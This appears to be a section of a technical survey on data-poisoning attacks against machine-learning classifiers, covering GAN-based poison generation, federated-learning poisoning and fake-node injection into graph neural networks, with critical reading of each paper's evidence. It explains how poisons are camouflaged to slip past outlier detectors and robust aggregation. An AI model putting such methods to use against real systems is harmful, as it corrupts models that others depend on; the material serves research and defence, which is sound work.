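where $X$ is the genuine training data, $w$ are the model's weights and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on clean validation data. This is a bi-level problem, with the choice of poison as the outer problem and the victim's training as the inner one. Xiao's attack on LASSO has this form.

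To improve a poisoned point, the attacker needs to know how moving it would change the trained weights. For simple models, the attacker can calculate this change by inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, but doing so takes a great deal of computation for a network with millions of weights. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that bi-level problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently, even when the outer problem is linear and the inner one quadratic.

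*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) attacked neural networks by running a limited number of training steps and then differentiating backwards through them. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), that work applied the method only to a single-layer network, and a 2020 method extended the idea to realistic architectures. Some research on the optimisation itself still uses simple victim models. For example, *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) attacked a linear model by adding small amounts of noise to 9,000 of 45,000 training images.

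pGAN avoids this calculation by holding the classifier's weights fixed during each generator step. It gives up an exact measure of harm, but once trained, its generator can produce any number of poisoned points at little extra cost.

### An earlier generator without a discriminator for realism

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, had already used a generator instead of searching for individual points. The generator is an autoencoder, which compresses an input and then reconstructs it. It turns a normal image with a wrong label into a poisoned one. The victim takes a training step on the poisoned image, and the attacker then measures the victim's loss on a group of normal images. The generator receives a reward if this loss has risen since the previous attempt. This reward is closer to the attacker's aim than pGAN's, because it depends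 on the victim's loss on normal data after training on the poison.

Yang and colleagues compared the generator with a direct method that changes one pixel value at a time and measures the effect on the victim. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the direct method took 3,448 seconds per poisoned image and the generator took 14.4 seconds when both used 1,000 normal images to measure the loss. Either method reduced the victim's accuracy from 71.2% to about 21%. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the generator was also faster but did less damage. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 16.6% with the generator and to 8.8% with the direct method. Yang and colleagues note that regular retraining of a larger network could weaken the attack, so these drops in accuracy are not a good guide to its effect in practice.

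This system had no term for resemblance to genuine data. Yang and colleagues found that a defender could detect the poison by checking the victim's loss on each incoming example. On MNIST, the smallest loss on poisoned data was clearly larger than the largest on normal data. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a later method that adds a "pseudo-update" to stabilise the alternation between generator and victim. The survey presents pGAN as the version that balances effectiveness against stealth.

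### What pGAN learned at different fidelity weights

Muñoz-González and colleagues first trained pGAN on two slightly overlapping clouds of 500 points, each drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The victim was a logistic regression, which separates the clouds with a straight line. At $\alpha = 1$ the poisoned points matched the cloud with the same label. As $\alpha$ fell, they moved towards the overlap, and at 0.2 most were still too close to genuine points to count as outliers. At $\alpha = 0$ they lay far from both the overlap and the genuine points with the same label.

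They then trained a new logistic regression on 40 genuine points and eight poisoned ones, without a filter. The attack was very effective at $\alpha = 0$ but had little effect at the other settings. With only two features and well-separated classes, few plausible points could do much harm.

In the main MNIST experiment, the victim classifier had to tell 3s from 5s. The researchers trained five generators for each of five values of the fidelity weight $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.9, and tested each generator ten times on newly trained classifiers. A filter removed suspected outliers before the classifiers were trained. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the setting with the strongest attack, the test error rose from 2.5% without an attack to more than 12% when poisoned images made up 40% of the training set. Larger values of $\alpha$ increased the error less.

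The attacker controlled a larger share of the images labelled 5 than the 40% figure suggests. Each classifier's training set had 500 images per class before filtering, and the poisoned images replaced genuine 5s to keep the classes equal in size. At 40%, 400 of the 500 images labelled 5 were fake.

On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the victim's task was to distinguish sneakers from ankle boots. The generator produced low boots and high-topped sneakers, all labeled "ankle boot". The error without an attack was 4.75%, higher than on MNIST, but poisoning raised it less. Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the structure of the problem as well as on how well the victim separates the classes.

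They also compared pGAN with label flipping, which puts false labels on genuine images. They argue that plain label flipping would probably do more harm without a defence but is easier to detect, so they flipped only the labels of images closest to the average of the other class. pGAN at $\alpha = 0.1$ still did more damage. Label flipping raised both false positives and false negatives, whereas pGAN raised mainly false positives, which gave the attacker more control over the kind of error. However, the researchers devised this version of label flipping themselves, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

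The damage shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images, even though poisoned images always made up 20% of it. A targeted attack could still succeed at the larger size. To attack a classifier of all ten digits, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained pGAN against a surrogate that classified only 3s and 5s, then trained the ten-digit classifier on 10,000 images. With 4% poisoning, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the classifier's overall error rose only slightly. But only about 9% of MNIST images are 5s, so if the 400 poisoned images replaced genuine 5s, as in the two-digit tests, they made up nearly half of the images labeled 5.

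### Why the filter removed more genuine images than fakes

The filter used 500 trusted images per class. To judge an image, it drew 20 trusted images of the same class and measured the distance to the five nearest. The researchers set the distance threshold so that 95% of genuine images would pass, or 90% in a second test. The filter removed about 5% and 10% of the genuine images, as expected. At every $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, it removed a smaller share of the poisoned images, so filtering slightly increased the poisoned share of the training set.

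Genuine handwriting includes odd digits that lie far from most others, and a distance filter removes these first. The generator produces few images in such sparse regions, because imitating rare 5s does little to improve its objective. Its images are therefore more typical than the genuine ones when judged by distance, although many are hard to read as either digit.

Even at $\alpha = 0$, where the generator is not trained to imitate genuine data, the filter did not remove many poisoned images. Muñoz-González and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two digits, since even an image that looks like a 3 lies fairly close to genuine 5s. This weakens the experiment as evidence for camouflage, because we can infer little from the filter's failure at higher values of $\alpha$ about how much the discriminator contributed.

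### Limits of the evidence

pGAN's experiments assume a white-box attacker. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this unrealistic in most practical settings and defend it as worst-case analysis. In the two-class image tests, the victim had the same layers and training method as the classifier inside pGAN. The ten-digit test shows some transfer to a different victim, but only between closely related networks.

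The attacker also controls the labels. Someone who can submit images but not label them could not run this attack directly, because an annotator might label an ambiguous digit as a 3. The poisoning fractions are also high. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that attackers can usually poison less than 30% of the data.

The researchers tested only one type of detector, and it did not check the classifier's loss on the poisoned images, which pGAN's generator is trained to increase. Yang and colleagues' detector does check this loss. A filter that trained a classifier on trusted data and then checked for large losses would have been a harder test.

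### Poisoning a model that many clients train together

Later GAN attacks often target federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or factories, train copies of a model on their own data. A server averages the copies into a global model and sends it back for the next round. The server never receives the data, so it cannot filter individual images and can only compare the models that clients upload. A camouflaged attack therefore has to make those models look normal.

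Early attacks of this kind used a GAN to produce data for the attacker. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) describes an attack in which the GAN reconstructs other participants' private training data, which the attacker then uses to train a malicious model. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attacker who poses as an ordinary device and trains a GAN to mimic the other devices' data.

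*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv et al., 2026) builds the false label into the GAN. Suppose an attacker wants a factory's classifier to label scratches as stains. During training, the discriminator receives genuine pictures of scratches labelled "stain" and learns to accept the pair. The generator then produces pictures of scratches when given the label "stain". In tests on pictures of steel surfaces, power lines and textures, the attacker controlled 40% of the clients. The global model classified an average of 84% of the source class's test images as the attacker's chosen class, while its overall accuracy fell by about nine percentage points.

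PoiCGAN has no fidelity weight, but the length of the GAN's training has a similar effect. On the texture images, the attack's success rate peaked at about 80% after 200 rounds. Images from shorter training lacked the source class's features, while longer training made them so realistic that the attack amounted to ordinary label flipping, which conflicted with the honest clients' training.

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, keep the labels correct and make the images worse. Their VagueGAN produces blurred, noisy versions of a client's own data. It has no classifier as a third player, so nothing in the objective measures harm. Instead, they modify the discriminator's objective with a suppression factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

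$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log((1+\kappa)D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-(1+\kappa)D(G(z)))].$$

They argue that a larger $\kappa$ moves the generator's ideal output further from the genuine data. But replacing $(1+\kappa)D$ with a single function gives the ordinary GAN objective, so $\kappa$ changes nothing when the discriminator is ideal. In their experiments, a larger $\kappa$ still made the attack stronger and easier to detect. This effect must come from imperfect training, and they deliberately stop training after about half the time VagueGAN needs to converge.

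In a newer attack from largely the same group, *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data through a series of small steps. The table shows the global model's test accuracy, in per cent, when 30% of clients are malicious, data is spread evenly among clients and the server has no defence. CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet contain photographs in 100 classes.

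| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping | Heavy noise | VagueGAN | PCDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7 | 46.7 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 49.3 | 42.0 | 36.2 | 29.4 | not tested |

The attacks do much more damage on the harder tasks. Sun, Gao and colleagues observed that accuracy on these datasets takes longer to recover after a round with several malicious clients. The differences between VagueGAN and PCDM are less reliable. On CIFAR-100 with 20% malicious clients, VagueGAN did more damage than PCDM. The 2026 figures for VagueGAN also equal the 2024 figures after rounding, although the default number of clients is given as 60 for the 2024 experiments and 100 for the 2026 experiments.

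VagueGAN users can be detected because their models change little from one training round to the next. Sun, Gao and colleagues first used principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many variables, to reduce each uploaded model to two numbers, and looked for clients whose models lay far from the rest. With four malicious clients among 20, this found an average of 3.5 label flippers but only 0.6 VagueGAN users. They then measured how much each client's models varied between rounds. In one run, the average distance of a client's models from their own centre was between 0.9 and 1.4 for VagueGAN users and between 3.3 and 8.3 for honest clients. The VagueGAN users' models varied less because each user kept training on similar generated data. A detector that used both measures found an average of 3.9 of the four VagueGAN users. The detector needs at least one client that the server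 can trust completely, and an attacker who keeps changing the generator might evade it.

PCDM uses a diffusion model to add the missing variety, and the same detector reportedly fails against it. Further tests used ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, with aggregation rules that limit the influence of unusual models. With 30% malicious clients, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 66.0% to 55.3% under plain averaging, but only from 64.0% to 61.2% under LASA, which filters each layer of the uploaded models separately. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell about six percentage points under LASA, roughly as much as under plain averaging. Under Multi-Krum, which keeps only the models closest to their neighbours, accuracy fell by two points or less on either dataset, but it was so low without an attack that the defended model still ended up less accurate than the undefended, poisoned one.

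## How are convincing fake nodes added to a graph?

A node injection attack adds new nodes and links to a graph without changing the existing ones. It often can't make tiny adjustments, as an image generator such as pGAN can with each pixel. For example, Cora, a standard test graph, contains 2,708 machine-learning papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features, each of which is 1 if a particular word occurs in the paper and 0 if it doesn't. A GNN uses the features and links to sort the papers into seven topics. A fake paper could have any of $2^{1433}$ feature lists, and it could be linked to ten genuine papers in about $6\times10^{27}$ ways.

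Attacks on image classifiers commonly use the gradient of the classifier's error to change every pixel slightly. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* that these methods assume continuous inputs and cannot work directly on zeros and ones. Rounding the result does not help, because it removes small changes, such as 0.1 in each of a thousand entries, that together may produce a wrong label.

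Realistic word features are also sparse. *Intruding with Words* (2024), which builds its own word features from the papers' text, reports that on average 6% of a Cora paper's entries are 1, and never more than 17%. If an attacker sets each entry of a fake paper to 0 or 1 with equal probability, about half will be 1, so a defender can spot the fake by counting them.

The attacker must choose a fake node's features and links together, because a GNN combines them. A fake node without links has no effect on genuine nodes, whatever its features. The effect of a link depends on both the fake node's features and the genuine node it connects to. If a GNN averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, a fake neighbour gets a quarter of the weight at a node with two genuine neighbours, but only 1/22 at a node with 20.

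Attack methods choose a fake node's features and links in different orders. *JANUS* generates the features first and then the links. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, choose the links first and then fit features to them. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) trains one system to choose both, and notes that a search guided only by the victim model's answers is inefficient and unstable in such a large space of possible features and links.

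### Greedy-GAN: one entry at a time

Wang and colleagues' basic attack, Greedy, starts with fake nodes that have no features and no links. It tries to raise

$$J=\sum_{i\in S}\Big(\max_k f_{ik}-f_{iy_i}\Big),$$

where $S$ is the set of target nodes, $f_{ik}$ is the GNN's score for putting node $i$ in class $k$, and $y_i$ is the node's correct class. A node adds nothing to the sum while its correct class has the highest score, and it adds more the further a wrong class pulls ahead. Taken literally, the formula gives a gradient of zero for every correctly classified node, so the program presumably compares the correct class with the best wrong one.

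At each step, Greedy computes the gradient of $J$ for every link and feature that a fake node could have. It adds the link and the feature with the largest gradients, then recomputes the gradients. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it only estimates the effect of a jump from 0 to 1. Recomputing the gradients at each step limits how much the errors in these estimates build up.

Greedy-GAN adds a discriminator $D$, a small network that examines only each node's features. The attack now seeks

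$$\max_{\text{links, features}}\;\min_{D}\;\; J + c\,L(D),$$

where $L$ is the discriminator's classification loss, which the attacker raises by choosing features that look genuine. The fidelity weight here is $c$, which corresponds to $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ in the generic objective, so $c=0.1$ means an $\alpha$ of about 0.09. In each round, the attack makes 100 greedy updates to the links and features and then updates the discriminator ten times. Greedy-GAN can also remove a link or feature that it added earlier.

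Greedy-GAN edits one particular set of fake nodes. Despite its name, it has no generator network that turns random numbers into nodes, so an attacker who wants more fake nodes has to run the search again, which pGAN does not require.

### What the discriminator changed

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues chose 100 target nodes at random and added fake nodes equal to 2.5% of the graph, each with about ten links. They tested two versions of the GNN on Cora and on Citeseer, a similar citation graph. The symmetric version uses Kipf and Welling's weighting, and the row-wise version takes a plain average. The table shows the GNN's accuracy on the target nodes, without a defence or retraining, and how well a separate classifier detected the fake nodes from their features. The classifier's F1 score combines the share of fake nodes it caught with the share of nodes it flagged that were fake.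 A perfect score is 1.

| | Cora, row-wise | Cora, symmetric | Citeseer, row-wise | Citeseer, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean graph | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy, random fake nodes | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, Greedy | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy, Greedy-GAN | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Detector's F1, Greedy | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Detector's F1, Greedy-GAN | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

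The discriminator made the fakes harder to detect in all four cases, though only slightly in the last, and it barely weakened the attack. On row-wise Cora, Greedy-GAN did more damage than Greedy, but the difference was only three of the 100 target nodes.

With a perfect search, a penalty for unrealistic features could never make an attack stronger. Wang and colleagues suggest that Greedy tends to get stuck, for example by repeatedly changing the same link, and that the discriminator's loss makes the search smoother. *JANUS* reports a larger effect of this kind. On Citeseer, the full method made an undefended GNN misclassify 66.9% of the targets, compared with 43.2% when the researchers removed both of its mechanisms for realism. They conclude that stealth directly enables a strong attack. A more cautious interpretation is that the realism mechanisms helped an imperfect search find better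 solutions, and that there could still be a trade-off between strength and realism among the best possible attacks.

The detection test was weak because Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on fake nodes with random features, not on nodes from either attack. A low F1 score shows that Greedy-GAN's features don't resemble random ones, which is much easier to achieve than resembling genuine ones. A defender could instead run Greedy-GAN and train a classifier on its output. The attack's own discriminator was trained on such nodes, but Wang and colleagues do not report its accuracy.

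They also varied the weight $c$ from 0.001 to 1,000 on row-wise Cora. Accuracy stayed between 0.04 and 0.08 for every value up to 10 and reached only 0.33 at 1,000. They conclude that Greedy-GAN can keep features realistic without losing its effectiveness. However, they give no F1 scores for the different values of $c$, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger weight improved the camouflage.

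Camouflage may also weaken the attack only slightly because the discriminator does not take the links as input. $L$ does not depend on them, so the attack chooses links only for the damage they do, whatever the value of $c$. On Cora, it could add about 68 fake nodes and 680 links, or about ten links per fake node, compared with an average of four per genuine node. The choice of links may account for most of the damage that remained at $c=1{,}000$.

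Other results also suggest that links matter. On Citeseer, adding fake nodes equal to 1% of the graph reduced accuracy to 14% when each had ten links and to 6% when each had 25. In one typical run on the same dataset, Greedy cut the GNN's accuracy from 78% to 4% on nodes with at most five links but left it at 100% on nodes with more than 20. To check that the graph still looked normal, Wang and colleagues counted its connected components, which are groups of nodes with no links to the rest of the graph. Cora had 78 before the attacks and between 70 and 72 afterwards. A node with an unusual number of links would barely change this count.

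Greedy-GAN also needs a fairly large group of fake nodes. For attacks on a single target, Wang and colleagues added only three and left out the discriminator, because it would have overfitted to them.

Continuous features make the attacker's task easier. On a graph of Reddit posts with 602 continuous features, fake nodes cut a GNN's accuracy on single targets from 0.98 to 0.07. Across eight datasets, *JANUS* used one fake node and one link to cause misclassification rates of 41% to 67% on graphs with discrete features and 79% to 99% on graphs with continuous ones. The graphs also differ in other ways, so the type of feature may not explain the whole gap.

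### GAFNC: a generator for zeros and ones

GAFNC, Jiang and colleagues' attack on fraud classifiers, does use a generator network, which turns random numbers into the fake nodes' features. A separate set of trainable numbers determines the fake nodes' links. The discriminator is a graph convolutional network, so it classifies each node using its neighbours' features as well as its own. Greedy-GAN's discriminator had no access to the neighbours' features. The victim GNN trains on the enlarged graph, and the generator receives gradients from both the victim and the discriminator.

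A neural network normally outputs continuous values. If a generator gave a fake paper the value 0.3 for a word, the discriminator could identify the paper as fake at once, since genuine papers contain only zeros and ones. Dong and Yang (2018), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Binary Neurons by End-to-end Backpropagation*, describe three ways around this problem. A generator can approximate discrete values with continuous ones, as *JANUS* does, or learn by reinforcement learning, with rewards for good choices. Dong and Yang use the third method, outputting exact zeros and ones and estimating the gradient.

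Their binary neurons come in two types. Both use the sigmoid function $\sigma(x)$, which converts any number $x$ into a value between 0 and 1. A deterministic binary neuron outputs 1 if $\sigma(x)$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A stochastic one outputs 1 with probability $\sigma(x)$. At $\sigma(x)=0.3$, the deterministic neuron always outputs 0, while the stochastic one outputs 1 30% of the time.

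Neither type has a useful gradient, because a slight change in $x$ usually leaves the output unchanged. The backward pass of training therefore treats the neuron's output as $\sigma(x)$ and uses the sigmoid's slope, which is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$ in this example. The discriminator still receives only zeros and ones, but training can now raise $x$ when a higher value would help, even before the output changes.

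Dong and Yang tested this on black-and-white handwritten digits and called the results preliminary. Both types of neuron produced digits of similar quality. The generator suffered mode collapse with the ordinary GAN objective, but not with two objectives based on the Wasserstein distance. GAFNC combines binary neurons with an ordinary logarithmic loss, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how varied its fake nodes are.

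### Learning where to attach the nodes

GAFNC chooses links with an edge mask, an idea Jiang and colleagues adapted from methods for finding the important regions of an image. The mask contains one trainable number for each link a fake node could have. Jiang and colleagues used Cora's largest connected component, which has 2,485 nodes, so 20 fake nodes have 49,890 possible links. A sigmoid turns each number into a link strength between 0 and 1. The links between genuine nodes stay fixed.

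Two penalties apply to the mask. One is the sum of all the strengths, which discourages the attack from using many links. The other is the entropy of each strength, which is greatest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so penalising it pushes each strength towards 0 or 1. The paper prints both terms with plus signs in an expression the generator maximises, so their weights would have to be negative for them to work as penalties.

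Jiang and colleagues attacked a two-layer graph convolutional network by adding 20 fake nodes, between 0.1% and 0.8% of each graph. They used three citation graphs and a graph of Amazon products that customers often buy together. They also tried replacing the learned features or links with random ones, or the learned features with ones copied from genuine nodes. The table shows the network's error rate without a defence, except in the last row, which gives the share of nodes that a target attack moved into the chosen class.

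| Fake nodes' features | Fake nodes' links | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fake nodes | No fake nodes | 0.150 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 0.061 |
| Random | Random | 0.215 | 0.320 | 0.418 | 0.136 |
| Random | Learned | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.278 |
| Learned | Random | 0.230 | 0.445 | 0.485 | 0.216 |
| Copied | Random | 0.229 | 0.353 | 0.438 | 0.118 |
| Copied | Learned | 0.333 | 0.401 | 0.476 | 0.186 |
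| Learned | Learned, global attack | 0.488 | 0.697 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
| Learned | Learned, target attack | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.537 | 0.405 |

The paper's text gives average success rates of 71% for the global attack and 74% for the target attack, but the figures in the table average 52% and 59%. The higher numbers instead match the share of errors that the attack caused. On Cora, for example, the global attack raised the error rate from 0.150 to 0.488, so it caused 69% of the errors. The same calculation is less meaningful for the target attack because that attack succeeds only if a node ends up in one particular class, while a clean model's overall error rate includes mistakes of every kind.

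On Cora and Amazon, learned links did much more damage than learned features when the other part was random. On CiteSeer and PubMed, the two did about equal damage. Learning both did the most damage on every graph.

The PubMed results are hard to explain. Twenty copies of genuine nodes, attached at random, more than tripled the error rate in a graph of 19,717 nodes. If each copy had PubMed's average of about 4.5 links, together they would have been linked to only about 90 genuine nodes. In *GANI* by Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), adding 5% random nodes, almost a thousand, left a similar GNN's accuracy on PubMed practically unchanged. Jiang and colleagues do not say how many links each fake node received, and a much larger number could explain the difference. Copied features with random links also produced the damage, so camouflaged features cannot explain it.

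Jiang and colleagues illustrate the target attack with a single Cora paper. Two fake nodes, one two links away and the other three, caused the poisoned GNN to misclassify the paper but not its immediate neighbours. Features travel only two links in a two-layer network, so the more distant fake node's features could affect the paper's classification only by changing the model's weights during training.

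### How well GAFNC hides

To test the camouflage, Jiang and colleagues used an outlier detector from *COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). It flagged 100% of fake nodes with random features but only 12% of GAFNC's. For each feature, COPOD estimates the probability of a value at least as extreme, then adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get an outlier score. When the features are words, each word in a paper raises its score, and rarer words raise it more. If the random features came from coin flips, the fake papers would have contained many times more words than genuine ones, and that alone could explain the perfect detection rate.

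Results from one detector are limited evidence, and COPOD does not examine links or give a higher score to an unusual combination of common words. The 12% figure also has no false-alarm rate to compare it with. If COPOD also flagged 10% of genuine nodes, it did little better than chance on GAFNC's nodes, but if it flagged only 1% of genuine nodes, it found a useful signal.

GAFNC's objective has no fidelity weight, so Jiang and colleagues did not trace how harm changes with camouflage, but their comparisons give a rough idea. With learned links, the average error rate was 35% for copied features, 52% for GAFNC's features and 41% for random features. COPOD would flag copied nodes about as often as the originals, so departing from genuine features added 17 percentage points of error for GAFNC. Random features were both easier to detect and less harmful than GAFNC's. These three results are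 too few to establish how harm varies with camouflage, and they do not show how much harm GAFNC could do at a given detection rate.

Jiang and colleagues claim to be the first to study poisoning attacks on GNNs with a generative adversarial method. But Wang and colleagues had already retrained GNNs on graphs with Greedy-GAN's fake nodes in 2018, and accuracy on the 100 target nodes fell to between 0.01 and 0.11. The claim would be easier to defend if it were limited to GAFNC's objective, which includes the victim's training, whereas Wang and colleagues designed their nodes against a fixed GNN and retrained it afterwards.

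### Attacks without a GAN

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents NIPA, an attack that treats poisoning as a series of decisions. At each step, a program picks a fake node, another node to link it to, and a label for the fake node. Its reward is 1 if the change makes the attacker's own simulated classifier less accurate, and −1 otherwise.

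Splitting each step into three decisions makes the search manageable. With 28 fake nodes in Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers in seven classes, there are more than 550,000 combinations of fake node, link and label. When the program makes the three decisions separately, it compares fewer than 2,900 options in total.

A GNN retrained on Cora-ML with 1% fake nodes had an accuracy of 79.0%, compared with 85.4% on the clean graph and 84.0% with randomly placed fake nodes. With 10% fake nodes, accuracy fell to 69.8%. Sun and colleagues found that the poisoned graphs had similar link statistics to the originals. For example, the number of triangles rose from 1,558 to 1,566 with 1% fake nodes and to 1,612 with 10%.

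The features are much less convincing. NIPA gives each fake node the average features of the genuine nodes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and Sun and colleagues left better features to future work. Fang and colleagues object that most features of a genuine node are zero, so the noise can overwhelm everything else. In a graph with 0/1 features, a defender could find these nodes by looking for values other than 0 and 1. The links also depend on genuine users accepting them. The 2020 conference version, *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, assumes that people on social networks tend to accept friend requests from strangers.

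GANI builds its fake nodes' features from simple statistics. It assigns each fake node a random class, then gives it that class's most common words, using as many as an average genuine node has. It copies the node's number of links from a randomly chosen genuine node, up to a limit of twice the average.

A genetic algorithm then chooses the neighbours. It starts with 40 candidate sets of links, then recombines and randomly alters them, selecting for sets that make a surrogate GNN misclassify the most nodes. Many sets tie, so GANI picks those that most reduce homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or labels. In Cora, an average of 88% of a paper's neighbours share its label.

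Adding 5% fake nodes with GANI lowered a retrained GNN's accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 77.3%. Links again mattered more than features. Fake nodes with GANI's features and random links left accuracy at 83.0%, the same as entirely random fake nodes, while those with random features and GANI's links reduced it to 79.5%.

Fang and colleagues then ran DOMINANT, a detector that learns to reconstruct a graph's links and features and ranks nodes by how badly it reconstructs them. When it flagged as many nodes as the attack had added, none were fake. On Cora and PubMed, however, it tended to rank fake nodes as less anomalous than genuine ones. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake node as more anomalous than a random genuine one, was 0.32 on Cora and 0.20 on PubMed, compared with 0.5 for chance. A defender who reversed the ranking on PubMed would therefore have an AUC of 0.80.

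A simpler check, searching for duplicate features, would also find GANI's fake nodes, because GANI gives identical features to all fake nodes of the same class. Its 124 fake nodes in Cora had only seven different feature lists. Fang and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to the features, but this would leave another clue. GANI excludes nodes of the fake node's own class from its possible neighbours, so a fake paper with the typical vocabulary of one topic has links only to papers on other topics. HAO and CANA address such mismatches. HAO limits the loss of homophily, while CANA makes a fake node's whole ego network (the node, its nearby neighbours and their links) resemble those of genuine nodes.

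## What changes when a fake node's surroundings must also look normal?

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) traces the mismatch between fake nodes and their neighbours to the same freedom that makes node injection powerful. It proposes the Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO), which rewards fake nodes for resembling their neighbours.

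### How injected nodes break homophily

Chen and colleagues compared injection with attacks that edit an existing graph. Suppose an editing attack changes the classification of node $u$ by linking it to node $v$. An injection attack can instead insert a new node $w$ between them, with features that have the same effect on $u$. The attacker can then keep adjusting $w$'s features to do more damage. For a simplified GNN without non-linear functions, they proved that the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best editing attack, with an equal or smaller budget. However, this comparison counts one injected node as equal to one edited link, even though the node adds two links and a full set of features.

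These adjustments also make $w$ less like $u$. Chen and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Under their assumptions, the similarity between $w$ and $u$ never rises during the attack and usually falls. A defender can therefore delete links between dissimilar nodes or reduce their influence, as the GNNGuard defence does. Chen and colleagues proved that deleting links below a suitable similarity threshold makes the injection attack less harmful than the editing attack it started from.

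Suppose a GNN averages each node's two features with those of its neighbours, and puts the node in class A if the first average is larger and in class B otherwise. A target and its two neighbours all have the features (2, 1). The attacker may add one neighbour with features between −4 and 4. The most harmful choice is (−4, 4), which changes the target's averages to (0.5, 1.75) and puts it firmly in class B. But the fake's cosine similarity to the target is −0.32, so a defence that deletes links with negative similarity would remove its link. A fake with the features (0, 4) gives averages of (1.5, 1.75), which still puts the target in class B, but narrowly. Its similarity is 0.45, so the defence keeps the link.

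HAO builds this compromise into the objective:

$$\min\; L_{\text{atk}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} h_u.$$

Here $L_{\text{atk}}$ falls as the attack does more harm, $n$ is the number of fake nodes, $h_u$ is the similarity between fake node $u$ and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features, and $\lambda$ is the fidelity weight. If $L_{\text{atk}}$ in the example is the target's first average minus its second, (0, 4) scores better than (−4, 4) under HAO once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.3.

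Chen and colleagues tested HAO on six datasets and 38 victim models, many of them designed to resist attacks. For each group of defences, they reported the accuracy of the best one. On Cora, they optimised the fake nodes' features with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps within a permitted range. Under this attack, the best similarity-based defence was 83.1% accurate, compared with 85.7% on the clean graph. With HAO, accuracy fell to 52.6%. This was worse than the 61.8% scored by a neural network that ignores links, whose predictions for existing nodes cannot be affected by injected ones. The best combination of robust models and extra training measures still reached 78.0% under HAO.

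The gain on Cora was much smaller when averaged over all the defence models, with HAO reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 56.6%. A larger $\lambda$ weakened the attack against a GNN with no defence.

A defender can also find fakes directly by checking how well a node fits its neighbours. *Feature-Context Consistency* describes a detector that learns how honest accounts' features relate to the average features of their neighbours. It then flags any account whose features look hardly more plausible when its neighbours are considered than when they are ignored. The detector's AUC was at least 0.96 against each of four attacks on a network of Ethereum wallets and a network of Reddit users. Unlike HAO, none of these attacks adjusted a fake account's features to suit its surroundings, which made them easier to detect.

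In some networks, nodes don't normally resemble their neighbours. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) point out in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* that fraudsters tend to link to honest users to hide, so many links in a fraud network join dissimilar nodes. GNNs designed for fraud detection take this into account. In such a network, a penalty that always favours similarity could make fake nodes less typical.

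### Matching whole ego networks

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* that HAO often fails to hide fake nodes from ordinary outlier detectors. They used part of ogbn-products, a graph of Amazon products that customers buy together. One attack they tested, G-NIA, uses a neural network to design a single fake node for each target. With no defence, G-NIA caused the victim to misclassify about 99% of the targets. The detectors found 98% of its fake nodes, and removing those nodes reduced the misclassification rate to about 20%. With HAO, the detectors still found 91%. The invented example suggests one possible reason. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the features, so (0, 4) is as similar to the target as (0, 1), even though no genuine node there has a feature as large as 4.

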